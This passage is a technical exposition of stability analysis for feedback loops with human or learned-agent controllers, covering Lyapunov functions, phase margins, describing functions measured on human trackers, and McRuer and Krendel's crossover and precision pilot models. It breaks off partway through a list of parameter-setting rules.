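# Stability analysis of feedback loops controlled by a human or a learned agent

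## A feedback loop whose controller has no equation

In a feedback loop, a system's output influences its input. Such loops keep a room at 20 degrees, a car in its lane and an aircraft level. In each, a controller compares the system's actual condition with the desired one and acts on the difference. In control theory, the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies these loops, stability matters more than almost anything else, because feedback can create errors as well as correct them. A correction that is too late or too strong carries the system past its target, the next correction overshoots the other way, and the swings may grow. When the controller is a circuit or a few lines of code, engineers can write an equation for every part of the loop and prove that the swings die out. This is much harder to prove when the controller is an agent, meaning a person with a control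 stick, a trained neural network or a language model.

### The parts of the loop

*Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974), a survey for NATO's aerospace research advisory group, describes the simplest loop with a person in it. A screen shows the operator the error, which is the target minus the system's present output. The operator moves a stick to keep the error on a fixed mark. The stick movement is the command, and it drives the plant, the system under control (McRuer and Krendel call it the "controlled element"). The plant's response is the output, which is subtracted from the target to update the error. The agent, here the operator, and the plant form a closed loop because each responds to the other's output.

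In one common kind of plant, the command sets how fast the output changes. McRuer and Krendel use it as an idealization of steering a car, where the command changes the heading, and of holding the pitch of an aircraft that already has strong automatic stabilization. When the operator lets go, this plant does not return to its earlier state, so the operator has to keep making corrections.

A slightly nastier version will serve as an example. Let x be the distance of the output from a target at zero, and u the command. The plant obeys

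dx/dt = x³ + u,

where dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. Close to the target the cubic term hardly matters (at x = 0.1 it is 0.001) and the command alone sets the rate. Further out the term pushes x away from the target, and the push grows quickly. Now connect a controller that pushes back in proportion to the error, u = −kx, with strength k = 1. The closed loop is

dx/dt = −x + x³,

an equation that Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, works through as it stands. Splitting it into plant and controller makes it plain which term comes from which.

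### What stability means, and how to prove it

The loop can rest at x = 0, and at x = 1 and x = −1, where the two terms cancel. If x starts at 0.9, it initially moves inward at a rate of 0.17 and converges to zero. If it starts at 1.1, it moves outward, and under this equation it reaches infinity in less than one unit of time.

A resting point is stable if small disturbances stay small. Precisely, for every tolerance ε there is a distance δ such that any path starting within δ of the point stays within ε of it. The point is asymptotically stable if nearby paths also converge to it. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop returns to its target state. Here, that is every state between −1 and 1. Outside that interval, the controller still pushes in the right direction, but too weakly to bring the loop back to its target.

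One could establish all this by solving the equation, but most loops of practical interest have equations that nobody can solve in closed form. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way round this. Tedrake introduces it with a pendulum that has friction: the formula for its angle over time is out of reach, yet friction drains its energy whenever it moves, so it must come to rest. A Lyapunov function V generalizes the energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path the loop can take. For the example, V = ½x² is enough. The chain rule gives its rate of change:

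dV/dt = x · dx/dt = −x² + x⁴.

This is negative whenever x lies between −1 and 1 and is not zero. V therefore decreases along every path that starts in that interval, and the path converges to the target. We can show this without computing any paths. Here V certifies the whole region of attraction, but a Lyapunov function usually certifies only part of it. Failing to find one proves neither stability nor instability.

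### Gain, phase and delay

Much of the research on human operators instead describes loops by how they respond to sine waves. When the input to a stable linear system is a sine wave, the output becomes a sine wave of the same frequency once the start-up effects fade. *Feedback Control of Dynamic Systems*, by Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, explains that the output wave differs from the input only in amplitude, by a factor called the gain, and in timing, by an angle called the phase. Neither the gain nor the phase depends on the amplitude of the input.

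The transfer function G(s) gives the gain and phase at every frequency. It comes from replacing each time derivative in the linear equation with multiplication by s, then dividing output by input. Near its target, the example plant follows dx/dt = u, which becomes sX = U, so G(s) = 1/s. Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1 and ω is the frequency in radians per second, gives a gain of 1/ω and a phase of −90 degrees. Slow commands therefore move the plant much farther than fast ones of the same size, and the output trails the command by a quarter of a cycle at every frequency.

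With the controller included, the gain around the loop is k/ω, which equals one at the crossover frequency, ω = k. Instability tends to begin there, because a wave that returns from a trip round the loop with its original size and phase can continue without outside input. A course text on MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an amplifier with three identical lags and a low-frequency gain of 8. At √3 radians per second, each lag delays the wave by 60 degrees, for a total of half a cycle, and the subtraction that forms the error supplies the other half. The gain at that frequency is exactly one, so the loop oscillates at constant amplitude. With a low-frequency gain of 64, the oscillation grows.

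The phase margin is the extra lag at the crossover frequency that would bring a loop to the edge of instability. MathWorks' *Stability Analysis*, a software manual, treats the phase and gain margins as estimates of how fragile the stability is. The example loop lags by 90 degrees out of a permissible 180, so its phase margin is a comfortable 90 degrees. But suppose the controller reacts τ seconds late. A pure delay leaves the gain unchanged and adds a lag of ωτ radians, or kτ at crossover, so the loop is stable only while kτ stays below π/2, about 1.57. With k = 4 per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds leaves 44 degrees of margin. A delay of half a second makes the loop unstable, even though the controller still pushes in the right direction with the same strength. These figures hold near the target, where the linear approximation is good, but they do not measure the size of the region of attraction.

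### What the proof needs from the controller

Take the controller out of the Lyapunov calculation and put back the bare symbol u:

dV/dt = x⁴ + xu.

The first term comes from the plant and is never negative, so whether V falls depends on xu, and therefore on what the agent does at each x. If the agent pushes back half as hard as the original controller, the rate becomes −½x² + x⁴, and the guaranteed region shrinks from 1 to about 0.71 on either side of the target. If it pushes the wrong way, V grows from every starting point except the target. If the agent responds to where x was half a second ago, or to what it remembers of the last ten minutes, u is not a function of x. The state of the loop then includes the agent's memory, so ½x² is the wrong function to use.

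The proof does not strictly require a complete equation, however. Tedrake repeats the example with an uncertain coefficient, dx/dt = −x + αx³, where α may lie anywhere between ¾ and 1½. The same V decreases for every permitted α as long as x is within about 0.82 of the target, a smaller region than when α was known. Another variant adds an unknown constant push of up to ¼ in either direction. The resting point then depends on the push, so a return to zero is no longer guaranteed, but a path that starts within 0.82 of zero never gets further away than that. The same is not true of the smaller interval of 0.25, because the push can carry x out of it. The general form of the guarantee that a bounded disturbance produces only a bounded deviation is called input-to-state stability.

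Tedrake's uncertainty is in the plant, but the same algebra works for an uncertain agent. Let u = −kx, where k may vary between ½ and 2 from moment to moment for no known reason. V still falls everywhere within 0.71 of the target. An inequality can therefore replace an equation, provided that it holds for every command the agent might give. This condition is the weak point, because somebody has to establish the inequality for the actual agent, and it has to cover the timing of the agent's commands as well as their strength. With a delay of one second, an agent with k = 2 destabilizes the loop even though k is within the permitted range.

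### Networks, language models and people

A neural network controller does have an equation, but its size makes it hard to analyze. The network multiplies the measured state by a table of known weights, adds known offsets, typically sets negative results to zero, and passes what remains to the next layer, until the last layer outputs a command. A unit that zeroes its negative inputs has two modes, so a hundred such units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of modes, roughly 10³⁰, each with its own linear control law. Most of these combinations never occur, but finding out which ones do is itself a large computation. For the one-dimensional plant above, anyone can plot the network's command against x, but no such plot is possible for a walking robot with dozens of state variables. Tedrake points out that even a person who already has a candidate V may be unable to check that it decreases at every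 state if the expression is complicated enough. Testing many sample points leaves the states between them unchecked.

Language models add another difficulty. A language model writes text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that it computes from all the text so far. Used as a controller, it reads a description of the state and writes a command. That command depends on x, but also on the phrasing of the instructions, earlier exchanges still in the model's input, and random sampling. The same x can therefore produce different commands at different times. Always choosing the most likely piece of text removes the randomness, but not the dependence on wording.

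Good behaviour on average does not guarantee stability either. Suppose an agent in the example loop gives the correct command, u = −x, in 99 cases out of 100 and the reverse, u = x, in the other. If the reversal comes at x = 0.9, the state crosses 1 within about 0.06 units of time, and the correct command is then too weak to bring it back. A useful theorem about such an agent has to cover either probabilities or the worst command that can reach the system.

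A person's control law can only be inferred from observed behavior, which depends on the conditions of the experiment. In *Manual Control Cybernetics*, a review of the field, Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017) call the ability to adapt to changing situations a defining attribute of human controllers, and add that, as automation spreads, it is often the only reason for keeping a human in the loop. The standard models nevertheless assume a fixed linear law. To fit these models, experimenters record a fully trained person over a long run, which averages out the adaptation.

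### The objection of 1930

Engineers saw this difficulty before they had the tools to do anything about it. In December 1907 the US Army Signal Corps advertised for a flying machine that would be "at all times under perfect control and equilibrium", a requirement on pilot and machine together, and for decades afterwards designers met it largely by trial and error. William Lewis Cowley and Sylvia Skan explained in 1930 why calculation had not taken over, in a British report called *A Simplified Analysis of the Stability of Aeroplanes*. (McRuer and Krendel, who retell the episode, spell the first name "Crowley"; the bibliography in MacTutor's *Sylvia Skan's papers and reports* has Cowley, and places Skan at the National Physical Laboratory.)

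They wrote that mathematical study of an aeroplane under a pilot's control was "almost impossible on account of the adaptability of the pilot". Even if an investigator found the laws by which a pilot gets the best out of one machine, nothing could be inferred about the next, because the pilot will change methods to suit it, perhaps without noticing. There are also too many laws a pilot could follow for a general analysis to cover them all.

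The problem is more basic than human variability. Control engineers normally characterize each part of a loop separately and then calculate how the parts will behave together. This procedure fails if the controller's law changes with the plant, because a measurement of the agent is then valid only for the loop in which it was made.

McRuer and Krendel accept this point and add that the pilot's behaviour depends not only on the aircraft but also on surroundings, training, fatigue, motivation and the experimenter's instructions. But they argue that the main obstacle in 1930 was the lack of a quantitative theory of feedback, rather than the pilot's adaptability. By the early 1940s investigators had such a theory, and the war had created an urgent need for data on weapons that people had to steer. The British electrical engineer Arnold Tustin then began to measure gunners' behaviour.

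This is convincing as history, but it is an incomplete answer to Cowley and Skan, because a theory of feedback does not stop a pilot from adapting. McRuer and Krendel give a better answer. In their account, a pilot adapts to make up for the machine's deficiencies, and the combined loop has to be stable and accurate like any other good loop. This requirement rules out most of the control laws a pilot might conceivably use, and it makes the loop as a whole more regular than the person in it. Researchers still dispute how far this goes. Mulder and colleagues hold that the field can so far model "only the exception in manual control, and not the rule", and that widely accepted predictive models exist only for well-trained people doing one narrow task, cancelling an unpredictable error on a screen.

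Researchers have found five ways to proceed without an equation for the agent. They can measure the agent at work and fit a model to it, though the model applies only under the conditions in which they measured it. They can assume only a bound on the agent's behaviour, for instance passivity, which means that the agent never gives out more energy than it initially stored plus what it has taken in. If the agent is a neural network, they can compute a certificate of stability from its weights. They can sample the behaviour of the agent or the whole loop and infer stability from the samples, usually with a stated probability of being wrong. Or they can put a protective layer between the agent and the plant that changes a command only when it would take the system out of a chosen safe set.

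## How a human controller is measured

Tustin measured gunners to find the law by which they aim. His subjects turned a handle to steer a power-driven gun onto a moving target, and he compared the handle's movement with the aiming error they could see. McRuer and Krendel quote him as hoping that this relation would prove "approximately linear", because engineers could then use the same theory for gunners that they already used for automatic gun control.

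It did, up to a point. The speed of the handle depended on the error and on how fast the error was changing, after a short delay. But the real movement was jerkier than this rule, and strayed from it haphazardly. Tustin's answer was to split the behaviour in two. The describing function is the linear relation that best fits the person's output for a given kind of input, and the remnant is the part of the output that this relation does not explain. (McRuer and Krendel credit him with both ideas, though several people arrived at the describing function independently in the 1940s.)

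This split is possible for any system, because a best linear fit always exists and nearly always leaves something over. The split is useful for a stability analysis only if the fit is about the same each time and the leftover is small.

### From a switch to a person

The idea is easiest to see on a device whose law is known. Take a controller that is just a switch: it pushes with full force M in one direction when the error is positive and in the other when it is negative. Feed it an error A sin ωt and it produces a square wave of height M. Fourier analysis breaks that wave into a sine at the input frequency, with amplitude 4M/π, and weaker sines at three, five, seven times that frequency and so on. The sinusoidal describing function keeps only the first of these and divides it by the input:

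N(A) = 4M / (πA).

In general N is a complex number, like the value of a transfer function at one frequency, but it depends on the size of the input. If the controller pushes equally hard whatever the size of the error, then making the error ten times larger makes the gain ten times smaller. The sines that N leaves out carry about 19 per cent of this controller's output power.

People notice that a sine wave repeats. Elkind (1956), in *Characteristics of Simple Manual Control Systems*, an MIT doctoral thesis, points out that an operator predicts a slow sine wave and follows it almost exactly in step, but lags behind an irregular signal. A sine-wave test would therefore measure the operator's ability to predict a repeating signal, which is no use to a pilot in gusty air.

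Experimenters use a random-looking target instead, and the definition changes to suit it. The random-input describing function is the linear relation whose predicted output has the smallest mean-square difference from the actual one. To calculate it, they first reduce each recording, by Fourier transform, to one complex number per frequency. The cross-spectrum of two signals is the average of one signal's number multiplied by the complex conjugate of the other's. Anything without a consistent phase relation between the two averages out to zero. If r is the target, e the error on the screen and u the person's command, the describing function at each frequency is

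H = (cross-spectrum of u with r) / (cross-spectrum of e with r).

### Why not divide output by error?

The target r seems an unnecessary complication. The person sees e and produces u, so why not compare those two directly?

The trouble is that the loop carries the person's own noise back to the screen. Write n for the remnant and G for the plant. At any one frequency, u = He + n and e = r − Gu. Solving the pair gives

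u = (Hr + n) / (1 + GH) and e = (r − Gn) / (1 + GH).

The remnant is in both signals, so they are correlated even where the person is not responding to anything. If w is the share of the error's power that comes from the target, then dividing the cross-spectrum of u and e by the power of e gives, on average,

wH + (1 − w)(−1/G).

The estimate is a blend of the person's response and the negative inverse of the plant. Suppose the plant is 1/s, the frequency is 3 radians per second, and the person is a gain of 3 with no delay. If half the error's power comes from remnant, the estimate is 1.5 − 1.5j, which is a gain of 2.1 with a lag of 45 degrees. The experimenter would conclude that the person has a reaction delay of about a quarter of a second, when there is none.

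The bias toward −1/G is especially a problem for stability analysis because a loop is on the edge of instability when GH = −1, which means H = −1/G. Noise alone therefore makes the loop look closer to oscillation than it is.

Levison (1985), of BBN Laboratories, shows that if the experimenter divides the cross-spectra for each run and then averages the ratios, the estimate stays close to −1/G when there is enough remnant, however many runs are included. Averaging each cross-spectrum over the runs before dividing avoids this. The remnant has no consistent phase relation to a target that the experimenter chose, so it averages out of both cross-spectra as runs are added, and their ratio approaches H. McRuer and Krendel call the −1/G error perhaps the most common pitfall in practice.

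When one person closes several loops, measuring each describing function requires its own outside signal. In *Measurement of Pilot Describing Functions in Single-Controller Multiloop Tasks*, Stapleford, Craig and Tennant (1969) had pilots fly a simulated landing approach, with simplified Boeing 707 dynamics, using the elevator to control both pitch and altitude. They injected two independent commands to separate the two responses within one run. The pitch response was much like that of a pilot tracking pitch alone. At low frequencies, though, the calculation divides by the difference between two nearly equal measurements, so small measurement errors become very large errors in the result.

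### A tracking experiment, step by step

In Elkind's experiment, the subject watched an oscilloscope with a fixed dot at the centre and a small circle that moved away from it by the amount of the error. This is a compensatory display, which shows only the error. The subject tried to keep the circle around the dot by moving a pencil-like stylus, weighing 35 grams, over a second screen. The circle moved exactly as far as the stylus did, so the plant was G = 1.

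In most tests the target was a sum of between 40 and 144 sine waves with different frequencies and arbitrary phases. The sum looks random, but the experimenter can reproduce it exactly. Later laboratories often used about ten sines. McRuer and Krendel recommend choosing the frequencies so that every sine completes a whole number of cycles in the run. The Fourier transform then puts each sine in a single frequency slot, and the slots in between contain only what the person adds.

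Three members of MIT's staff were the subjects in nearly all the tests. They practised for about 30 four-minute runs over roughly a week before Elkind kept any data. Each recorded run lasted five minutes, and he discarded the first minute to allow the subject time to settle. A purpose-built analogue computer calculated the spectra from magnetic-tape recordings of the signals.

Elkind's plant had a transfer function of 1, so he needed to measure only the target and the output. If T is the closed-loop ratio of output to target, the person's describing function is H = T/(1 − T). To find the remnant, he used T to predict the output power due to the target and subtracted that from the total output power.

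Levison describes a more direct method for use with a digital computer and well-separated sines. The experimenter computes the Fourier coefficients of the error and the command, and estimates the describing function only at the target's frequencies. Power at neighbouring frequencies must be remnant. If the remnant varies smoothly with frequency, its average power there also estimates the remnant at the sine's own frequency. Experimenters usually accepted a frequency only if the power at the sine exceeded this estimate by 6 or 7 decibels, a factor of four or five, in both the error and the command.

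Levison found that applying this check run by run makes the average gain too high, because it keeps the runs in which remnant happened to reinforce the response and drops those in which remnant happened to cancel it. It is better to keep all the runs, average the cross-spectra, and then calculate the uncertainty of the result. In Levison's formulas, each decibel of standard error in the gain corresponds to 6.6 degrees in the phase. If the gain is known to within 2 decibels, or about 26 per cent, any phase margin calculated from it is therefore uncertain by 13 degrees.

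### How much of the behaviour is linear

At a given frequency, the share of output power that the linear relation explains is

ρ² = 1 − (remnant power in the output) / (total output power).

The figure needs some care. McRuer and Krendel note that it depends on how wide a band of frequencies the analysis takes in around each sine. Narrow the band enough and ρ² approaches 1 however noisy the person is, because hardly any remnant fits inside. Elkind's sines lay close together, so his values are less open to this objection. They depended heavily on how fast the target moved:

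| Highest frequency in the target (Hz) | Output power explained, within the target's frequency range | Mean-square error relative to the target's mean square | Part of that error above the target's frequency range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | at least 97% | 0.018 | 56% |
| 0.40 | at least 97% | 0.063 | 35% |
| 0.64 | at least 97% | 0.13 | 26% |
| 0.96 | about 90% | 0.69 | 25% |
| 2.4 | under half | 1.47 | 6% |

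The linear description seems to fit very well for slow targets, though it is less complete than 97 per cent suggests, because that figure leaves out frequencies that are absent from the target. Everything at those frequencies is remnant, and with the slowest target they contained more than half of the (very small) error. With the fastest target, the subjects' relative error was above 1, the value they would have got by leaving the stylus at the centre.

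The results were also repeatable. Elkind retested his subjects an hour, four hours and four days after the first session. The standard deviation was about 3 per cent for the closed-loop gain and about 3 degrees for the phase. But feedback reduces the effect of the person's variation on the closed loop. Using H = T/(1 − T) and the error in the table, we find that a 3 per cent change in T at this target speed corresponds to a change of roughly 10 per cent in H.

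When Elkind varied the target's root-mean-square amplitude from a tenth of an inch to one inch, the subjects' characteristics with this display did not change significantly. Over the same increase in amplitude, the switch described earlier would have lost nine-tenths of its gain.

### What the result applies to

With H in hand, an engineer can multiply it by G, find the crossover frequency, and read off the phase margin, just as for a loop with an electronic controller. That is a linear stability test for one task, with one display, one plant and people at one level of training. McRuer and Krendel group the conditions that can change H into four classes, and Mulder and colleagues reproduce the same scheme in their 2017 review:

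- Task variables are the target and any disturbances, the display, the stick or wheel, and the plant.
- Environmental variables include lighting, temperature, vibration, noise and accelerations that the person does not control.
- Operator-centred variables are what the person brings along, such as training, motivation, fatigue and stress.
- Procedural variables include the instructions, the amount of practice, the order of the trials and the design of the experiment.

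The most important task variables are the plant and the display. McRuer, Graham and colleagues (1965), in *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems*, varied both plant and target in a long series of experiments to test and refine the linear model. The crossover model is based on the regularity in how people adapt to the plant. In Elkind's data, the mean-square error for the 0.64 Hz target fell by half when subjects could see the target and their own output separately instead of only the difference, which let them see where the target was heading.

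Training also has a measurable effect. A person's gain rises over successive practice runs and the delay shrinks, until both level off.

The effect of procedural variables, such as instructions and briefing, is easy to underestimate. Elkind told subjects to keep the circle as close as possible to the target. With the fastest targets on the second display, the same subjects could follow this instruction using two different control laws. They could try to reproduce the whole waveform, or ignore its fast components and follow only the slow ones. For the 2.4 Hz target, the first tactic gave a relative error of 1.65 and the second 1.34. McRuer and Krendel add that a badly briefed pilot may treat the apparatus like a pinball machine, while a very keen one may drift towards what the experimenter seems to want.

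A phase margin measured this way describes how close to instability this person chose to work. For an electronic controller, a gain margin of two means that the plant's gain can double before the loop goes unstable. But if the plant's gain doubles under a human controller, the person will normally reduce their own gain, and the old margin no longer applies. The test also could not have shown that the loop was unstable under the conditions of the experiment, because an unstable run does not last four minutes.

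### The remnant as a disturbance

Tustin had noticed that gunners' movements were jerky, and for years researchers argued over whether people control intermittently, looking and correcting about twice a second. Elkind doubted it, because his subjects could follow components as fast as 1 Hz, but he left the question open. Sum-of-sines targets later made it possible to check, because a person who sampled the error at a fixed rate would produce remnant at sharply defined frequencies. A fixed nonlinearity such as the switch would do the same, while random variation in the person's gain or delay would spread the remnant smoothly across frequencies. McRuer and Krendel report that the measured spectra are smooth, and conclude that the main source is random variation. This rules out sampling at a fixed rate, but people could still be sampling at irregular intervals. Random variation is also a less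 complete explanation when the plant forces people to respond to the rate of change of the error, because they then tend to move the stick in pulses, and the remnant grows.

Data from different laboratories agree best when the remnant is treated as noise added to what the person sees and is scaled by the variance of the error. On this scale, most measurements lie between 0.1/(9 + ω²) and 0.5/(9 + ω²) for plants that do not require a response to the error's rate. Calculations based on this fivefold range are rough.

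The scaling has a consequence for stability. More error produces more remnant, and the loop turns some of that remnant back into error. Let E be the error variance that the target alone would cause, and κ the error variance produced by the remnant per unit of error variance. The total σ² satisfies

σ² = E + κσ², so σ² = E / (1 − κ).

With κ = 0.2, the remnant raises the error variance by a quarter. As κ approaches 1, the variance grows without limit, even though H and G alone pass the linear test. A stability analysis that neglects the remnant can therefore be too optimistic, and Mulder and colleagues say modellers usually neglect it.

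Some remnant remains even when there is no target and hardly any error. McRuer and Krendel describe this residue as the "motor" that keeps signals circulating in an undisturbed loop. Because a loop with a person in it never quite comes to rest, it cannot be asymptotically stable in the strict sense. The error might still stay within some band, but an input-to-state guarantee of this requires a limit on the remnant's size, and these experiments measure only its average power.

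### Predicting oscillations

Engineers also use describing functions to predict limit cycles, the self-sustained oscillations that a linear model cannot explain. For example, suppose a switch with output ±M controls the plant dx/dt = u and reacts τ seconds late. The plant contributes 90 of the 180 degrees of lag needed for oscillation, so the delay has to supply the other 90, which gives a period of 4τ. Setting the gain around the loop to one then gives an amplitude of 8Mτ/π², or about 0.81Mτ.

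The exact motion is easy to check by hand. The output moves at constant speed M, passes the target, continues for τ seconds until the switch reacts, then reverses and does the same in the other direction. The result is a triangular wave with a period of 4τ and a peak of Mτ. The describing function gives the exact period but underestimates the peak by 19 per cent.

It does this well because the plant weakens the high-frequency sine waves that the calculation left out. In a loop that lets them through, the error can be much larger. The method can predict an oscillation that never occurs or miss one that does. Finding no predicted limit cycle therefore doesn't prove stability, as finding a Lyapunov function would.

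The experimenter measured the subject's describing function, H, with an irregular target so that the subject could not predict it. Once the loop starts to oscillate, the error on the screen is close to a sine wave, and people respond differently to sine waves than to irregular signals. The measured H may indicate how near the loop is to oscillating, but it was not measured under the conditions present during oscillation.

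## The crossover model and the limit set by reaction delay

A measured describing function applies only to one person controlling one plant, but a designer needs to know how a pilot will control an aircraft that nobody has flown yet. Cowley and Skan objected that the pilot would adapt to the new aircraft. McRuer and Krendel argue that this adaptation follows a pattern, and demonstrate it by testing operators on a series of plants.

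### Six plants

Their main subject was a professional instructor pilot with long practice at these tasks. A cathode-ray tube showed only the error, the target moved unpredictably, and the pilot pressed on a stiff stick held between thumb and forefinger. An analogue computer simulated the plant, which was the only thing they varied.

McRuer and Krendel then compared the recordings by eye. With the rate plant, 1/s, where the command sets the speed of the output, the stick trace had almost the same shape as the error trace. Shifting the stick trace 0.14 seconds earlier lined the two up, so the pilot was moving the stick in proportion to the error 0.14 seconds before. A delay of τ seconds has the transfer function e^(−τs), so the pilot's transfer function was H = Ke^(−0.14s).

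With the plant 1/s², where the command sets the output's acceleration, the integral of the stick trace resembled the error delayed by 0.43 seconds, while the stick trace itself did not resemble the error. The pilot was therefore responding to how fast the error was changing. When the output was proportional to the command, the stick followed the integral of the error, so the pilot was smoothing the error instead of anticipating it.

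The table lists all six results and omits the plants' own gains. K is the operator's gain, which differs from row to row.

| Plant G | Example from flight | Operator's law H | Delay τ (s) | Form of HG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | attitude, with automatic controls that hold whatever attitude the pilot commands | Ke^(−τs)/s | 0.18 (different subject) | e^(−τs)/s |
| 1/s | attitude, with strong automatic damping | Ke^(−τs) | 0.14 | e^(−τs)/s |
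| 1/[s(s + 3)] | roll of a conventional aircraft | K(s + 3)e^(−τs) | 0.16 | e^(−τs)/s |
| 1/s² | attitude of a spacecraft with its damper off | Kse^(−τs) | 0.43 | e^(−τs)/s |
| 1/(s − 2) | slow spiral divergence, held with the rudder | Ke^(−τs) | 0.07 | e^(−τs)/(s − 2) |
| 1/[(s + 3)(s − 1.5)] | pitch of an unstable aircraft | K(s + 3)e^(−τs) | 0.20 | e^(−τs)/(s − 1.5) |

The 0.18-second delay for the proportional plant, in the first row, can't be compared with the others because the subject was a relatively untrained non-pilot. The other five delays all come from one pilot. Anticipation seems to lengthen the delay, which tripled when the pilot had to respond mainly to the error's rate of change. The delay halved with a mildly unstable plant.

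### The regularity in the combined loop

The operators used four different laws, but the last column has only two forms. Those two are nearly the same at frequencies well above 2 radians per second, where subtracting 2 or 1.5 from s makes little difference. McRuer and Krendel write the common form as the crossover model:

H(jω)G(jω) = ω_c e^(−jωτ) / (jω), for ω near ω_c.

The model has two parameters. The crossover frequency ω_c combines the gains of the person and the plant, and the effective time delay τ combines all the person's lags in seeing, deciding and moving. McRuer and Krendel call the model "the only thread which has any pretensions to general applicability" in the subject.

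The loop takes this form because it must follow slow targets well and remain stable. The error is the target divided by 1 + HG, so following slow targets well requires a high gain at low frequencies. For stability, the gain must drop below one before the total lag reaches 180 degrees. In ordinary linear systems, a steeper drop comes with more lag. A gain that falls as 1/ω brings 90 degrees of lag, while one that falls as 1/ω² brings 180, which leaves no room for the lag from the person's delay. With the plant 1/s², the operator therefore has to supply 90 degrees of lead by anticipating. With a proportional plant, whose gain doesn't fall at all, the operator has to make the loop gain fall.

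This answers Cowley and Skan. If the crossover model holds, nobody has to measure the pilot's law separately for each machine, because dividing by the plant gives it:

H = ω_c e^(−jωτ) / (jωG).

The loop's form is therefore predictable because the pilot adapts to each machine. A pilot who used the same control law for every machine would produce a different loop each time, and some of those loops would be unstable. The prediction covers only the form, so the analyst still has to supply ω_c and τ, which both depend on the plant, the target and the person.

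The crossover model also covers only frequencies near crossover. This matters less than one might expect, because far below crossover the loop gain HG is so large that the error is small whatever its exact value, and far above crossover HG is too small for the feedback to have much effect. Operators are consistent where inconsistency would make them lose control. McRuer and Krendel report that people vary a good deal from run to run at low frequencies, where each has something like a personal style, but hardly at all near crossover. With an unstable plant, the variation nearly disappears.

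Matching traces by eye is imprecise, and these were short segments from single runs, so the spectral measurements of McRuer, Graham and colleagues are better evidence. For a target with components up to 2.5 radians per second, the best-fitting crossover model had ω_c = 4.75 rad/s and τ = 0.18 s with the rate plant, and ω_c = 3.25 rad/s and τ = 0.33 s with the acceleration plant. With the plant 1/(s − 2), the delay was 0.13 s, almost twice the figure in the table. The delays are in the same order as in the table but differ less from each other. The model matched the gain better than the phase, and at low frequencies the measured loops lagged more than it predicted.

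*Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model* (Jackson, 1967) describes a University of Michigan test in which a circuit ran the model alongside the real loop and continuously adjusted ω_c and τ to reduce the squared difference between the two outputs. Subjects controlled the rate and acceleration plants. The two-parameter crossover model represented the loop nearly as well as the best linear time-invariant model of any form. However, both parameters changed significantly with practice and target speed, and they varied between subjects and between plants. Using handbook values of ω_c and τ therefore means assuming that the handbook's subjects, practice and target resemble one's own.

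### Stability and phase margin

For stability, the crossover model is the delayed example loop from the first section, with ω_c in place of the controller's strength k. The stability limit found there from the phase lag also follows from the closed-loop equation, which shows in addition how the loop behaves before it reaches the limit:

s + ω_c e^(−τs) = 0.

The loop is stable when every solution s has a negative real part. With no delay, the only solution is s = −ω_c, which is stable. As the delay grows, a pair of solutions can become unstable only by crossing the imaginary axis, where s = jω and

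jω = −ω_c e^(−jωτ).

Comparing sizes gives ω = ω_c. Comparing angles gives ω_cτ = π/2 for the first crossing. The loop is therefore stable if

ω_cτ < π/2,

and the phase margin is π/2 − ω_cτ, in radians.

At a crossover frequency ω_c of 3 radians per second, the pilot's delay of 0.14 seconds reduces the phase margin by 0.42 radians, or 24 degrees, leaving 66 degrees. A delay of 0.43 seconds reduces it by 74 degrees, leaving 16. With the shorter delay, the gain could rise by a factor of 3.7, or the delay could increase by 0.38 seconds, before oscillations began to grow. With the longer delay, the limits are a 22 per cent rise in gain or another 0.09 seconds of delay.

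The loop begins to oscillate long before it becomes unstable. When ω_cτ is below 1/e (about 0.37), the equation has two real solutions and disturbances die away without oscillating. Above 1/e, the dominant solutions are complex and the response oscillates as it decays. At 0.42 the oscillation is hardly noticeable, but at 1.29 it takes many cycles to die out. This agrees with the recordings, in which McRuer and Krendel point out an almost periodic motion in the output of the acceleration plant, at a frequency that was not in the target.

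Why doesn't the operator simply turn the gain down? For a target whose power is spread evenly up to a frequency ω_i well below crossover, the model gives an approximate formula for the mean-square error, known as the one-third law:

(mean-square error) / (mean-square target) ≈ ⅓ (ω_i/ω_c)².

With a target up to 1 radian per second and ω_c = 3, the error is about 4 per cent of the target's mean square. Halving the crossover frequency raises the margin of the slower loop from 16 degrees to 53, but the error goes up to about 15 per cent. The instruction to keep the error small therefore pushes people towards the stability limit. (The formula leaves out the remnant, which the previous section treated as a further source of error.)

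For very fast targets, where ω_i is close to ω_c (about 0.8 ω_c in McRuer and Krendel's rule), more gain instead makes the error larger, and people respond by cutting their gain sharply. Elkind's subjects did something similar when they followed only the slow components of a target.

### The precision model and its adjustment rules

The crossover model describes the loop. For the person alone, over a wider range of frequencies, engineers use a longer expression that McRuer and Krendel call the precision model. Mulder and colleagues print it in this form, apart from small changes of notation:

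H = K · (1 + jωT_L)/(1 + jωT_I) · (1 + jωT_K)/(1 + jωT_K′) · e^(−jωτ) · H_nm

H_nm = 1 / {(1 + jωT_N)[1 + 2ζjω/ω_n − (ω/ω_n)²]}.

The person adapts the first fraction to the plant. T_L, the lead time constant, sets how strongly they respond to the error's rate of change, and T_I, the lag time constant, sets how much they smooth their response. The second fraction accounts for the extra lag at low frequencies. The exponential is the pure delay in perception and thought, so τ is shorter here than the effective delay in the crossover model, which also includes the lag from the muscles. H_nm describes the arm or leg, whose muscles take time to build up force and, together with the stick, can vibrate like a weight on a spring.

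At ordinary tracking frequencies, the limb acts like a further delay of about 0.1 seconds, based on the values McRuer and Krendel give for a foot on a stiff rudder pedal (T_N = 1/12 second and ω_n = 19 radians per second). A stick that moves freely, with no spring to push against, adds another 0.1 seconds because the person must also control its position. At a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, this extra delay reduces the phase margin by 17 degrees, so an aircraft designer can change the stability of the loop by changing the stick.

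The expression has nine parameters, enough to fit a great many curves. For prediction it depends on rules that fix the parameters in advance. McRuer and Krendel give rules to apply in this order:

1. Choose the lead or lag so that some gain makes the loop stable, preferably a wide range of gains. The loop gain should fall as 1/ω around crossover and be large at low frequencies. For the plant 1/[s(s + 3)], this means T_L = 1/3 second, which cancels the plant's own lag.
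2. Estimate a base delay τ₀ from how much anticipation the first rule demands. Then subtract 0.08 seconds for every radian per second of target bandwidth, because people tense their muscles when the target moves faster, and tense muscles respond sooner.
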